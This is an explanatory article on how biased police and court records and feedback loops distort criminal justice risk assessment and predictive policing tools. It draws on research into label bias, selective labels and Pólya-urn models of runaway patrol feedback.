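# Biased historical records and feedback in criminal justice prediction tools

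## How past decisions become training data

Criminal justice prediction tools apply statistical methods to records of past cases to make forecasts about new ones. A risk assessment tool scores a person's chance of being rearrested or missing court. Predictive policing uses past crime records to forecast where crime will occur or who will be involved, and directs police accordingly. Neither idea is new, and *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (Berk, Heidari and colleagues, 2017) dates the first American risk assessments to the 1920s.

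All of these tools depend on records that officials produced. An arrest is recorded because an officer was present and chose to make it, and a conviction because a prosecutor pursued the charge. The same entry can mean different things for different people. *It's COMPASlicated* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2021), a critique of the datasets that researchers use to study these tools, cites Sandra Mayson, a former public defender in New Orleans. Mayson recalled that three past arrests on a Black man's record suggested to her only that he had been living in the city, while three on a white man's record were a real warning.

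Once a tool is in use, its scores affect whom judges release and where officers patrol. Those decisions change the records that developers use to train the next version. Researchers call this a feedback loop.

### From case files to a score

A developer starts with closed cases. Each case has features, which are facts available at the time of the decision, such as age or prior convictions. It also has a label, the recorded outcome that the model should predict, such as a rearrest within two years. A fitting procedure searches for the rule that best links features to labels in the old cases. Officials then use the rule to predict outcomes for new people.

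The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which courts in several American states use before trial, is a simple example. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures built it from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions, according to *A Revalidation Study of Bernalillo County's Public Safety Assessment*. APPR's user guide, *How the PSA Works*, lists its nine factors. Three describe the present arrest: the person's age, whether the charge is violent, and whether another charge was already pending. The other six cover the person's past, including earlier convictions, missed court dates and any sentence to incarceration. A factor's points depend on how strongly it was associated with the outcome in past cases. The points produce two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear (missing a required court date while released before trial) and one for a new arrest, and a yes-or-no flag for violence.

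Each locality then writes its own table matching scores to conditions of release. A leaflet from Fresno County, California, pairs a failure-to-appear score of 1 and a new-arrest score of 2 with release on recognizance, in which the defendant is released on a promise to return to court. It pairs scores of 5 and 6 with release under pretrial services.

Other tools use machine learning instead of points. Berk and colleagues describe one, then under development, to help magistrates decide soon after an arrest whom to release. In their simplified version, the label was an arrest for a violent crime within 21 months. They used a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, and the useful features included prior record and the age at which a person was first charged as an adult.

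Suppose *Y* is the outcome, *L* is the set of legitimate predictors such as prior convictions, and *S* is the set of protected attributes such as race. Whatever the fitting procedure, the model approximates E(*Y* | *L*, *S*), the average outcome among people with a given *L* and *S*. When *Y* is rearrest, that average is the share of those people whom police arrest again. For an estimate from old cases to hold for new ones, both sets must come from the same joint probability distribution P(*Y*, *L*, *S*), as if drawn at random from one endless pool.

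According to Berk and colleagues, this requires that a court system had no meaningful change over the years in question in its statutes, its judges, its mix of offenders, or the practices of police, prosecutors and defence lawyers. A tool that affects decisions at all changes at least one of these.

### Patrol, bail, sentencing and parole

Police use forecasts to plan patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) describes PredPol, a commercial program that the Los Angeles police and other American forces had adopted. It treats crimes somewhat like earthquakes with aftershocks. Each recorded incident raises the predicted rate in its area, and the increase then fades. Officers go each day to the areas with the highest predicted rates. In its 2025 report *Automated Racism*, the campaign group Amnesty International UK counted at least 33 British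 police forces that had used a predictive system, 32 of them to make forecasts about places.

The influence of risk scores on bail decisions varies considerably. Bao and colleagues note that Kentucky has released some low-scoring defendants automatically, while most jurisdictions leave the final decision to judges, many of whom ignore the recommendation. Cook County, Illinois, adopted the PSA in 2015 and recommended detention for people with the highest scores, although the tool's guidelines prohibit that use. The Wisconsin Supreme Court has allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a widely studied risk assessment tool, as one factor among many in sentencing.

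Louisiana has gone further with parole. ProPublica and Verite News reported in April 2025 that, under a 2024 law, prisoners can seek parole only if a state scoring system called TIGER rates them as low risk. About 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings, though some of them could not have applied anyway. These differences between places matter because a score can reshape later records when it has the force of law but has little effect on them when judges ignore it.

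### The problem as Berk and colleagues stated it

In a 2017 paper, Berk and colleagues observe that training data for these algorithms necessarily reflect past practices, and that "insofar as the algorithms affect criminal justice decisions, existing training data may be compromised." Where this happens, officials no longer decide as they did when the data were recorded. Berk and colleagues recommend regular updates with the most recent data. They leave open whether online learning (updating a model continually as each new outcome arrives) has a role, how much historical data developers should discard when they revise the training data, and whether more recent data should count for more.

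Training data can be outdated, meaning it comes from a time when practices or conditions were different, or tool-influenced, meaning it comes from after a tool began to affect the decisions behind it. Suppose a county adopts a tool in 2020 and in 2025 considers retraining, that is, fitting the model again on newer data and using the new version. The county's 2015 cases describe a court that has since changed, while its 2024 cases describe the present court but include the old model's influence, because its scores helped determine which defendants went home and under what conditions. If the county drops the 2015 cases, it removes outdated data but also loses its only record of what happened before it adopted the tool.

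Developers typically do not revisit the training data or the structure of the algorithm once training is over, according to *Almost Politically Acceptable Criminal Justice Risk Assessment* (2019). Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) report in *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement* that gaps of ten or even more than 15 years between updates are common. New York City used its 2003 instrument for predicting missed court dates without an update until 2020.

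### Four routes from a tool to its later data

Police crime records depend partly on where managers send officers. Ensign and colleagues distinguish discovered incidents, which police observe themselves, from reported incidents, which residents tell them about. Two districts might have the same amount of drug dealing, while a forecast sends eight patrols a week to one and two to the other. If every second patrol comes across an offence, police will record four offences a week in the first district and one in the second, and these records will seem to justify the same split in the next forecast. In Ensign and colleagues' model, which is based on the Pólya urn from probability theory, residents' reports weaken this feedback loop but do not remove it.

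Courts and parole boards face a different gap because they see how a person behaves after release only if they release that person. Statisticians call the resulting records selective labels. Louisiana's parole board cancelled at least 70 hearings between August and mid-December 2024 because of prisoners' risk scores. Nobody will know how those prisoners would have done on parole at that point. Most will presumably leave prison eventually, but they will be older and will have served more of their sentences, so their later arrests are a poor substitute for the missing outcomes.

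A decision can also change the outcome. In *Feedback Effects in Repeat-Use Criminal Risk Assessments*, Laufer (2020) gives the example of a parole officer who responds to a high score with a curfew. The curfew limits the jobs the parolee can take, which makes unlawful behaviour more likely, and any arrest then appears to confirm the score. Conversely, if supervision or a reminder gets a high-scoring defendant to court, the file shows a kept appointment. A model retrained on many such files may rate similar people as safe to release without that help.

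A pretrial decision can also affect the criminal history that later assessments use. Laufer points out that after a felony conviction, every later assessment in a person's life will count that conviction towards the score. Laufer also cites research from Philadelphia in which detention before trial raised the rate of conviction. It is therefore plausible that a defendant with a high score stays in jail, is more likely to be convicted and perhaps sentenced to incarceration, and on the next arrest receives PSA points for both the conviction and the sentence. This can happen without any retraining, because the formula can stay the same while the defendant's record changes.

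*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts feedback loops by the part of the system that a decision changes. Patrol and release decisions determine which cases enter the training data with a recorded outcome. A curfew changes the label before anyone records it, but this creates a feedback loop only if someone later uses that label, for instance to retrain the model. A new conviction changes the person's features.

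Under the same classification, if cases join the training data regardless of what officials decided, retraining on them does not by itself create the kind of loop that patrol and release decisions do. A burglary forecast fitted only to residents' reports might come close to this, provided that patrols do not affect what residents report. Pagan and colleagues find that loops can perpetuate, reinforce or even reduce existing biases.

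### Change that would have happened anyway

Old records can become a poor guide to the present when crime rates fall, legislatures rewrite drug laws or police chiefs change their priorities. This can happen even where no court has adopted a prediction tool.

Montana and colleagues measured how large the resulting error can be. Using data on 1,057 people who grew up in Chicago, they trained models on those born between 1979 and 1988 to predict arrest between the ages of 17 and 24. They then applied the models to people born in the mid-1990s. A model with a short list of classic risk factors overpredicted arrests in the younger group by about 89%, and one with 35 features did so by about 56%. No official ever acted on these predictions, so feedback from the models cannot explain the overprediction. Earlier work on the same data had attributed the gap in arrests between the generations about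 equally to changes in behaviour and changes in policing.

Lowering every prediction by the same amount would not have fixed the models, because the risk factors had also changed. Having a first-generation immigrant caregiver was associated with fewer arrests in the older group but more in the younger. However, the sample came from the general population, and Montana and colleagues leave it to future work to determine whether such errors also appear among people who already have arrests or convictions.

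In practice, the two sorts of change tend to happen together. A later analysis by ProPublica and Verite News found that Louisiana's board paroled 185 people in the two years after January 2024, down 78% from 858 in the two years before. The score rule contributed to the drop, as did a new requirement of unanimous votes, a longer period of clean conduct before a hearing, and five new board members. The board's director also said that earlier reforms had depleted the pool of eligible prisoners. Anyone who later trains a model on Louisiana's parole records will have trouble telling how much of the difference between old and new cases came from the tool.

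### Calibration and ranking

A model can lose its calibration and still rank people correctly, so any claim that it has gone wrong should specify which property it has lost. A model is calibrated if its predicted rates match the actual rates, so that about 30% of people scored at 30% have the outcome. It ranks people correctly if those at higher risk receive higher scores. Suppose a tool accurately scores three groups at 20%, 40% and 60%, and their rearrest rates then halve to 10%, 20% and 30%. The tool still ranks the groups correctly, but every score is now twice the actual rate.

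The usual measure of ranking is the AUC, or area under the curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who did not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. In the Chicago study the AUC of the larger model slipped only from 0.730 in the older group to 0.712 in the younger, while its predictions ran 56% too high. An evaluation that reported the AUC alone would have found little amiss. (The smaller model fell further, from 0.726 to 0.669.)

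A steady AUC does not guarantee that a model picks out the right individuals. Montana and colleagues also trained models on the younger group and compared the two sets of rankings. On average, only 53% of the people one version placed in the riskiest quarter were also in the other version's riskiest quarter.

Whether accurate ranking or accurate risk levels matter more depends on the decision. A county that wants to give a hundred places on a support programme to the people at highest risk can manage with a good ranking. Detention requires accurate risk levels because its justification depends on how likely harm is. In *Social change and cohort differences in group-based arrest trajectories* (2021), Neil, Sampson and Nagin argue that errors in the level of risk matter more for criminal justice policy than errors in relative position. Montana and colleagues add that a tool that ranks people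 well but is badly calibrated could correctly identify the riskiest members of a group in which no one posed a high risk.

Fresno County's leaflet lists a success rate of 89% for a failure-to-appear score of 1. After a change in practice, defendants who score 1 might still be the most likely to come to court, but at a rate other than 89%. Category names do not show the probability at all. Bao and colleagues cite a study in which the predicted probability of rearrest for "high-risk" people ranged from 10% under one tool to 42% under another.

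## How well police and court records measure crime

A tool can be perfectly calibrated for rearrest and still misestimate the risk that someone will commit another crime. Suppose two people each have a 40% chance of committing another assault. Police in the first person's town make an arrest for half of all assaults, and police in the second person's town for a quarter. The first person's chance of rearrest is 20% and the second's is 10%, so a model that predicts rearrest correctly will rate the first person as twice as risky. Statisticians call this label bias, a systematic difference between the outcome in the records and the outcome that matters.

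Measuring label bias requires information about crime that does not come from arrests, and such information is scarce. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, cite two examples. In Seattle, researchers used surveys and field observation to estimate who was delivering drugs. They found that police concentrated resources in certain areas, which led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. Another team measured speeding from the movement of mobile phones and found that ticketing varied between neighbourhoods even after adjusting for the amount of speeding.

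### Records from unlawful policing

Another approach is to examine how police produced their records. In *Dirty Data, Bad Predictions*, Richardson, Schultz and Crawford (2019) identified 13 American jurisdictions that had used or developed predictive policing around the time that investigators or courts documented corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal policing there. In nine, data from the period of misconduct was available to train or run the predictive system. The public evidence was unclear for the other four.

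The evidence that prediction tools used biased police records varies a lot between places, and showing that a tool had access to such records is weaker than proving it used them. The evidence is strongest in Chicago, where from 2012 the police used versions of a Strategic Subject List that scored people's risk of being involved in a shooting, as victim or offender. Most of its variables came from arrest records, including arrests for drugs and weapons. The US Department of Justice examined the police department's records from 2011 to 2016 and found a pattern of unconstitutional conduct that fell disproportionately on Black and Latino residents. The version of the list made public in 2017 included 398,684 people, and 56% of Chicago's Black men under 30 had a score.

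A federal court found that the sheriff's office in Maricopa County, Arizona, had made unconstitutional and racially biased traffic stops of Latino drivers. Four cities in the county had used or piloted forecasting software, and some of them shared data with the sheriff. But Richardson and colleagues found no evidence that the sheriff's data had gone into any of these systems.

Police misconduct can raise or lower the amount of recorded crime. In a survey, more than a hundred retired New York police officers ranked captain or higher said that pressure to show falling crime had led some commanders to manipulate statistics. Some commanders went to crime scenes to talk victims out of filing complaints, which lowered the count of serious crimes. Other officers planted drugs on innocent people to meet arrest quotas. In Los Angeles, police misrecorded about 14,000 serious assaults as minor offences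 between 2005 and 2012.

Richardson and colleagues showed that the risk is widespread among departments with a history of misconduct. They did not estimate how inaccurate the forecasts were, because they did not compare any department's records with an independent measure of crime or test any system's forecasts.

### New York's stops and a planned bail tool

In 2013 a federal court held, in *Floyd v. City of New York*, that the city's police had stopped people unconstitutionally and with racial bias. Richardson and colleagues date the unlawful stops, searches and arrests to 2003–2012. According to *Stop, Frisk, and Assault*, a study of police use of force, the number of stops tripled between 2003 and 2009, and later reforms reduced it substantially.

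New York City later planned a new bail tool using data from 2009 to 2015. Four of those seven years fall within the period of unlawful stops. Police practice also changed greatly over the seven years, so identical defendant records from 2010 and 2015 could reflect quite different amounts of police attention.

A stop that ends in an arrest can affect a bail score in two ways. The arrest adds to the person's criminal history, which most tools use as an input. If the person is already awaiting trial, it also counts as a rearrest, which may be the outcome the tool is trained to predict. Suppose two men behave identically, each carrying a little marijuana one day in ten, but police search one of them ten times a year and the other once a year. The first can expect about one arrest a year and the second about one a decade.

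A tool that predicts only missed court dates would avoid part of this problem, because a court can record an absence no matter where the defendant lives. Police practice would still affect who came to court and how long their records were.

Correcting the data for the stops would have been hard. Before July 2024, the vast majority of investigative encounters by New York police went unreported, according to the Thurgood Marshall Institute's *Analyzing the first year of NYC police encounter data*. Richardson and colleagues also found that none of the legal settlements in the places they studied restricted later use of data from the unlawful period.

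### Arrests for violent offences

Many researchers accept that arrests for drug and traffic offences are a poor measure of behaviour, so they test risk assessment tools against arrests for violence. Police have less discretion over violent crimes, and the racial make-up of people arrested for them roughly matches what victims report in the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks a representative sample of American households about crimes, including those they did not report to the police.

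Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues tested this assumption in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), using nearly 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, each recorded as Black or white. They calculated the share of each type of offence that ended in an arrest.

| Offence | Incidents | Arrest rate, white offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
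|---|---|---|---|
| Murder and non-negligent manslaughter | 9,181 | 73% | 67% |
| Forcible rape | 103,309 | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 101,133 | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 596,324 | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 2,669,399 | 57% | 43% |

Police were more likely to arrest white offenders than Black offenders, the opposite of the gap that critics of arrest data usually have in mind. Much of the difference is geographical. In Memphis, where 89% of simple assault offenders were Black, 26% of simple assaults led to an arrest. In and around Nashville, where 57% of the offenders were Black, 54% led to an arrest. Within each area, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates, but pooling the two areas produces a gap of 15 percentage points. Memphis accounted for 51% of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5% of those by white offenders. Detroit has a similar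 effect on Michigan's figures.

Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders, who mostly have Black victims. Police may put less effort into solving crimes against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to cooperate. Differences in how departments record crime could also contribute. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

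A model trained on Tennessee rearrests would therefore tend to underestimate reoffending among the kinds of people more common in Memphis. This label bias would lower the scores of many Black defendants, whereas the bias in New York's stops would have raised them.

A single correction factor for race would make some of a tool's scores worse, because the racial difference in the odds of arrest varies by offence and by the victim's race. Fogliato and colleagues fitted a regression that controlled for the victim, the circumstances, the police agency and the state. The odds of arrest were about 27% higher for white robbers than for Black robbers, but only 3% to 4% higher for white people who committed assaults than for Black people who did. For most offences, white offenders had higher odds of arrest than Black offenders when the victim was white, but the difference shrank or reversed when the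 victim was Black.

The study covers only crimes that police knew about, and in 2019 victims reported only about two in five violent victimisations. Higher reporting rates among Black victims may partly offset the lower arrest rates, which would help to reconcile these figures with the victim survey. Either way, the racial totals could match even if there were large errors for particular cities and offences.

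### Why the size of the bias depends on the offence

An offence leads to an arrest only if police learn of it, identify a suspect and decide to act. Drug possession usually has no victim to report it, so the number of arrests depends heavily on where officers go and whom they search. Local police practice has less effect on the number of murder arrests, because police hear of most killings, assign many detectives to them and have little choice about whether to arrest a suspect.

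Cases of other offences drop out of the records at different points. Robbers are often strangers to their victims, and crimes by strangers are less likely to end in arrest. Some jurisdictions require officers to make an arrest for assaults between partners, while others leave the decision to the officers. White-collar crime barely appears in the data used in most predictive policing, although Richardson and colleagues cite an estimate that a quarter of households have been victims of it.

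Differences in arrest rates between offences distort the scores of any tool that combines several offences in one label. In Fogliato and colleagues' data, about 26% of known rapes and more than half of known aggravated assaults led to an arrest. If two men were equally likely to reoffend, one by rape and the other by aggravated assault, the first would be roughly half as likely to be rearrested. A tool trained on "any violent rearrest" would therefore rate the first man as lower risk. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that developers account for this difference or build separate tools for each type of crime.

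### When an extra feature makes a score worse

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that the common practice of giving a model every available feature can fail when the label is biased. Developers do this because they expect useful information to improve the model's predictions and the fitting procedure to ignore the rest.

Two men with two past arrests each may have committed very different numbers of offences. If police make an arrest for half of all offences where the first man lives and for a tenth where the second lives, the first has probably committed about four offences and the second about twenty. If past behaviour is a guide, the first man is less likely to offend again, but he may still be more likely to be rearrested because police watch his neighbourhood more closely. If he is, a model trained on rearrests that includes neighbourhood will give him the higher score. Without neighbourhood,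 the model would give both men the same score, which is a smaller error.

In the general rule, *Y* is the true outcome, such as reoffending, and *Y*′ is the label, such as rearrest. *X* is the set of features already in the model, and *Z* is a feature that a developer might add. If *Z* has a linear effect on the prediction, adding it makes predictions of *Y* worse when, among people with the same *X*, its correlations with *Y* and *Y*′ have opposite signs.

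Their theorem also implies a broader condition. If *c* is the weight that the model gives to *Z*, adding *Z* changes the mean squared error by

*c* × [Cov(*Y*′, *Z* | *X*) − 2 Cov(*Y*, *Z* | *X*)],

where Cov is the covariance, averaged over people with the same *X*. When *c* is positive, the error grows whenever the feature's covariance with the true outcome is less than half its covariance with the label. So a feature can do harm even if it has a weak correlation with crime in the expected direction.

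In the appendix to their 2023 preprint, Zanger-Tishler and colleagues set out a simple model in which arrests depend on behaviour and on how heavily police patrol the neighbourhood, and behaviour tends to persist. If neighbourhood has no effect on behaviour and each of the other links has a strength of 0.4, then among people with the same arrest record, heavy policing has a covariance of about +0.31 with later arrests and about −0.06 with later offending. Because the signs are opposite, a developer should leave neighbourhood out of the prediction tool.

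The researchers then compared two models using data on 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. One model used age and number of past arrests, and the other also used whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed district. The researchers had real rearrest data but did not know who had actually reoffended, so they simulated reoffending under a range of assumptions. The smaller model predicted simulated crime better when they assumed that people from heavily policed districts offended less than others of the same age and arrest record. The larger model predicted it better when they assumed that people from those districts offended more, by a large enough margin. Which model did better therefore depended on the assumption, and the simulation cannot establish which assumption is true.

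Stronger evidence comes from medicine, where researchers had a measure of the true outcome. Health systems choose patients for extra care with tools that predict future medical costs, as a stand-in for medical need. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues compared a model with 150 features to one with 128 that left out past costs and demographic details. The smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions, however many places the programme had. It also enrolled more Black patients. (To protect privacy, the data were a synthetic version of real patient records.)

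Many risk assessment tools leave out location but count past arrests, and that count still partly reflects how heavily police patrolled the area.

### When biased decisions lower a group's scores

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2019) shows that a model trained on biased decisions can reverse the bias. Under certain conditions, the more officials discriminated against a group, the lower the risk the model assigns to it.

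Their main example is a police search for contraband. *Y* is 1 if the person has contraband and 0 otherwise. *X* is what the police record, such as age and location, and *U* is what the officer sees but does not record, such as nervous behaviour. *R* is 1 for Black people and 0 for white people. The officer searches when

E(*Y* | *X*, *U*, *R*) ≥ *c* − *τR*.

The left side is the person's risk, given everything the officer can see. On the right, *c* is the risk at which the officer would search a white person, and *τ* is the amount by which the officer lowers that threshold for Black people, so a larger *τ* means more bias.

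Suppose that Black and white people with the same recorded features have true risks spread evenly from 0% to 40%, with an average of 20% in each group. A biased officer searches white people whose risk is above 30% and Black people whose risk is above 10%. Because of the higher threshold for white people, those searched have an average risk of 35%, compared with 25% for the Black people searched. A model trained on the results of these searches will therefore rate Black people as less risky than white people, although the two groups have the same true risks.

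In general, the model's prediction for a group equals the group's true average plus the extra risk that led officers to single out the people they searched. As *τ* rises, officers search more Black people who do not look especially suspicious, so this extra risk shrinks. If they searched every Black person, the extra risk would disappear and the prediction for Black people would be correct.

The result depends on the choice of label and training data. With the same numbers, three models would make these predictions:

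| What the model predicts | People in the training data | Prediction for white people | Prediction for Black people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contraband | Only those searched | 35% | 25% |
| A search | Everyone | 25% | 75% |
| A search that finds contraband | Everyone | 8.75% | 18.75% |

The last model treats everyone the officer did not search as having no contraband. It makes Black people look more than twice as risky as white people, and the gap grows with the officer's bias.

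Rambachan and Roth tested this effect using records of New York stops from 2008 to 2013, which include more than 350,000 searches. They kept only stops that included a search, and they represented *U* with the officer's stated reason for the stop, which they hid from the final models. They then discarded half the searches in ways that simulated different levels of bias. As the simulated bias against Black people grew, the model trained on search results ranked fewer Black people in the riskier half, while the other two models ranked more of them there. Because the researchers created this bias themselves, the test confirms the mechanism but doesn't measure how biased New York's officers were.

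The same reasoning can apply to bail. If a judge releases Black defendants only when they seem exceptionally safe, those released will have few rearrests, and a model trained on them will give Black defendants lower risk scores. This requires that the judge use information the model lacks and that the label be accurate. Rambachan and Roth assume an accurate label, which is reasonable for contraband unless officers plant it or ignore it. The assumption is less reasonable for rearrest, because an offence counts only if police detect it, much as in the last row of the table. A bail tool could therefore contain two opposing errors, and its developers would not know which was larger.

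Most tools also exclude race. Rambachan and Roth show that the effect still occurs if the other features predict a person's race well enough. Otherwise, the gap between the groups' average scores can move in either direction.

### Whether to use the records at all

Richardson and colleagues want to restrict or ban the use of police data from periods of unlawful practice. They doubt that vendors could clean the data, because deleting known false arrests would not add the crimes that police ignored or talked victims out of reporting.

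A coalition of civil rights and defence groups has objected more broadly to letting New York judges consider a defendant's future dangerousness. Its letter, the Bronx Defenders' *Bail Reform Letter to Governor Cuomo* (2017), argues that tools for predicting dangerousness would worsen racial bias, and that the state could reduce its jail population without them.

Supporters of the tools reply that the alternative is a human decision, which may also be biased. According to the Center for Justice Innovation's *Beyond the Algorithm* (2019), supporters see the tools as a corrective to individual judges, while opponents think they amplify bias under the guise of science. Koepke and Robinson write in *Danger Ahead* that many places adopted the tools as part of reforms meant to jail fewer poor, low-risk defendants, and especially fewer people from racial minorities. In the data from Arnold, Dobbie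 and Yang's *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, judges were 3.6 percentage points more likely to require monetary bail from Black defendants than from white defendants, although this figure alone does not separate bias from differences between cases.

Supporters of these tools are right that officials still have the records after a tool is withdrawn. A judge without a score still sees the defendant's past arrests, and may give them more weight than a formula would. The case for a ban is therefore weakest where officials would use the same records anyway, but less consistently.

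The objection to training prediction tools on police records is stronger where policing has since improved. New York's police had sharply reduced their stops by the time a tool trained on 2009–2015 data could have been used, so the tool would have carried the effects of the old stops into new bail decisions. Judges would have seen the same arrests, but they could at least have asked how each one came about.

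## Mathematical models of feedback in police and court data

Misconduct and uneven detection would distort police records even without prediction tools. Feedback is a separate problem, and a mathematical model can isolate it by assuming that officers record crime accurately wherever they go. Ensign and colleagues built such a model for patrols, and Laufer built one for repeated risk assessments of the same person, both starting from the Pólya urn.

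The original urn, which Eggenberger and Pólya introduced in 1923, starts with one white ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with one more of the same colour, and repeats this many times. If the first ball is white, the chance of white on the next draw rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Renlund (2010), in *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation*, explains that the urn served as a simple model of contagious disease, in which each infected patient a doctor sees makes the next one more likely to be infected.

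The share of white balls eventually settles at a random value. When the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely, according to Robin Pemantle's *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*.

### Patrols as draws from an urn

Ensign and colleagues imagine one officer who covers two districts, A and B. Each ball in the urn stands for a recorded crime, and its colour shows the district. Every day has three steps:

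1. The officer draws a ball, notes the colour and puts it back.
2. The officer patrols the district of that colour.
3. If the officer discovers a crime there, one more ball of that colour goes into the urn.

A district with 70% of the recorded crime therefore has a 70% chance of a visit. The aim is for each district's share of patrols to match its share of actual crime. Ensign and colleagues justify this aim by arguing that a force with just enough officers to stop every crime would need to distribute them this way.

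Most of the other assumptions favor the tool. Officers find crime at its true rate in both districts, so there is no label bias. Crime rates stay fixed, and patrols do not deter anyone. The forecast uses only the count of past incidents. At first, the data include only incidents that patrols discover, so a district without a patrol adds nothing that day.

### Equal crime rates

Suppose a patrol has the same chance of discovering a crime in either district. The urn then behaves like Pólya's, only more slowly, because no ball goes in on days when the officer finds nothing. If the urn starts with *n*<sub>A</sub> balls for district A and *n*<sub>B</sub> for district B, A's long-run share of patrols is a random draw from the distribution Beta(*n*<sub>A</sub>, *n*<sub>B</sub>). The probability of a share *x* is proportional to

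*x*<sup>*n*<sub>A</sub> − 1</sup> (1 − *x*)<sup>*n*<sub>B</sub> − 1</sup>.

The crime rate does not appear in this formula. Only the starting records and luck affect the result.

An urn might hold 60 balls for A and 40 for B when the correct share is 50% each. The next ball added has a 60% chance of being A's, which would raise A's share to 61/101, and a 40% chance of being B's, which would lower it to 60/101. Weighted by these chances, A's average share stays at exactly 60%, so the true rates have no influence on it.

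A large starting archive preserves an old imbalance more reliably than a small one, because chance has less effect on the final shares. If the archive starts with 60 and 40 balls, A's final share will usually fall between 50% and 70%. If it starts with 6 and 4, A's share could easily be 45% or 75%. If the officer chose a district by tossing a fair coin each day, the records would gradually approach an even split, whatever the starting counts.

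### Rates of 10% and 11%

Suppose a patrol discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. If the urn starts with equal numbers of balls for A and B, the next ball added is for B with probability 0.11 / (0.10 + 0.11), or 52.4%. That is also B's true share of the crime, so a system that stopped there would be correct. But each extra ball for B leads to more visits to B, which add more balls for B.

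If *λ*<sub>A</sub> and *λ*<sub>B</sub> are the two crime rates and *x* is A's current share of the balls, the average direction in which *x* moves depends on

(*λ*<sub>A</sub> − *λ*<sub>B</sub>) *x* (1 − *x*).

When B has more crime, this expression is negative for every share between 0 and 1, so A's share keeps falling until it reaches zero. Ensign and colleagues use a theorem of Renlund's to prove that all patrols end up in B with probability 1, however many balls A had at the start, which they call a runaway feedback loop.

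The system treats district B as if it had all of the crime, when it has 52.4%. This makes the forecast wrong and harms B's residents, who are subject to every patrol. A police force that only wanted to discover as many crimes as possible might still accept this outcome, since B is the slightly better place to look.

The theorem does not give the speed of convergence, which can be extremely slow when the rates are close. In this urn, B's count grows roughly as A's count raised to the power of *λ*<sub>B</sub>/*λ*<sub>A</sub>, here 1.1. Starting from 50 balls each, B would typically reach two-thirds of the balls only after about 150,000 recorded crimes. A single officer would need nearly 4,000 years to find that many. A wider gap between the districts makes the process much faster, so the 10% and 11% example is best read as proof that any difference, however small, eventually matters.

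### Adding reports from residents

Real forecasts also use reported incidents. Let *w* be the weight that the model gives to reported incidents, so that discovered incidents have weight 1 − *w*. Ensign and colleagues assume that residents, like officers, report crime at its true rate. If B has more crime than A, A's share of patrols settles at

*x*\* = (1 + *κ*)/2 − √[((1 + *κ*)/2)² − *sκ*].

Here *s* is A's true share of crime, *λ*<sub>A</sub>/(*λ*<sub>A</sub> + *λ*<sub>B</sub>), and *κ* measures how strong the reports are relative to the feedback:

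*κ* = *w*(*λ*<sub>A</sub> + *λ*<sub>B</sub>) / [(1 − *w*)(*λ*<sub>B</sub> − *λ*<sub>A</sub>)].

The formula gives these long-run shares for district A:

| Weight on reported incidents | Rates of 10% and 11% | Rates of 10% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (the correct share) | 47.6% | 33.3% |
| 50% | 46.4% | 26.8% |
| 10% | 37.6% | 8.9% |
| 1% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

Reports weaken the runaway effect because A's residents keep adding records even on days when the officer is in B, so A's share cannot fall to zero. The effect persists because the officer still visits B more often and discovers crimes there on top of those that B's residents report. A's share settles where these two influences balance, which is below its true share unless the model ignores discovered incidents.

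With equal weights and similar crime rates, the remaining error is only about one percentage point. It is much larger when the rates differ or when residents report few of the crimes, as with drug offences. Ensign and colleagues point out that forecasts are also least useful when districts have similar crime rates, because a force gains little from moving patrols between them.

Renlund's theorem implies that the initial counts affect the long-run share only when the two crime rates are equal and there are no reports. If the rates are equal and reports have any weight, the share goes to one half from any starting point. In this model, truthful reports therefore eventually correct for outdated data, but they do not fully correct for data influenced by the tool.

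This depends heavily on the assumption that residents of both districts report crime at the same rate. If the districts have equal crime, but people in A distrust the police and report half as often as people in B, a model trained only on reports will permanently send A one-third of the patrols, even though it has no feedback loop.

### Correcting for where the officer went

Ensign and colleagues propose a simple change to how the model handles discovered incidents. After an officer discovers a crime, the model draws a second ball and adds the new record to the urn only if the two balls have different colours. A crime discovered in A therefore has a chance of entering the data equal to B's share of the balls. The more often officers patrol a district, the smaller the share of its discovered incidents that the model keeps.

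Suppose the districts have equal crime and A gets 90% of the patrols. Officers will discover nine times as many crimes in A, but the rule keeps 10% of them, compared with 90% of those in B. The two districts then add records at the same rate, because

0.9 × 0.1 = 0.1 × 0.9.

In general, A adds records in proportion to *x* × *λ*<sub>A</sub> × (1 − *x*), and B in proportion to (1 − *x*) × *λ*<sub>B</sub> × *x*. The factor *x*(1 − *x*) is the same for both, so new records arrive in the ratio of the true crime rates however patrols are currently divided, and the urn moves towards the correct shares.

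The rule is closely related to inverse-probability weighting, which survey statisticians have used since Horvitz and Thompson described it in 1952. If some households are ten times as likely as others to be in a survey, each of their answers counts for a tenth as much. For patrols, a crime discovered in a district with a 90% chance of a visit would count as 1/0.9, or about 1.1, and one in a district with a 10% chance would count as 10. Weighting keeps every record, whereas the second-ball rule discards 82% of discovered incidents in the 90/10 example, but a few records with very large weights can make the weighted forecast fluctuate widely.

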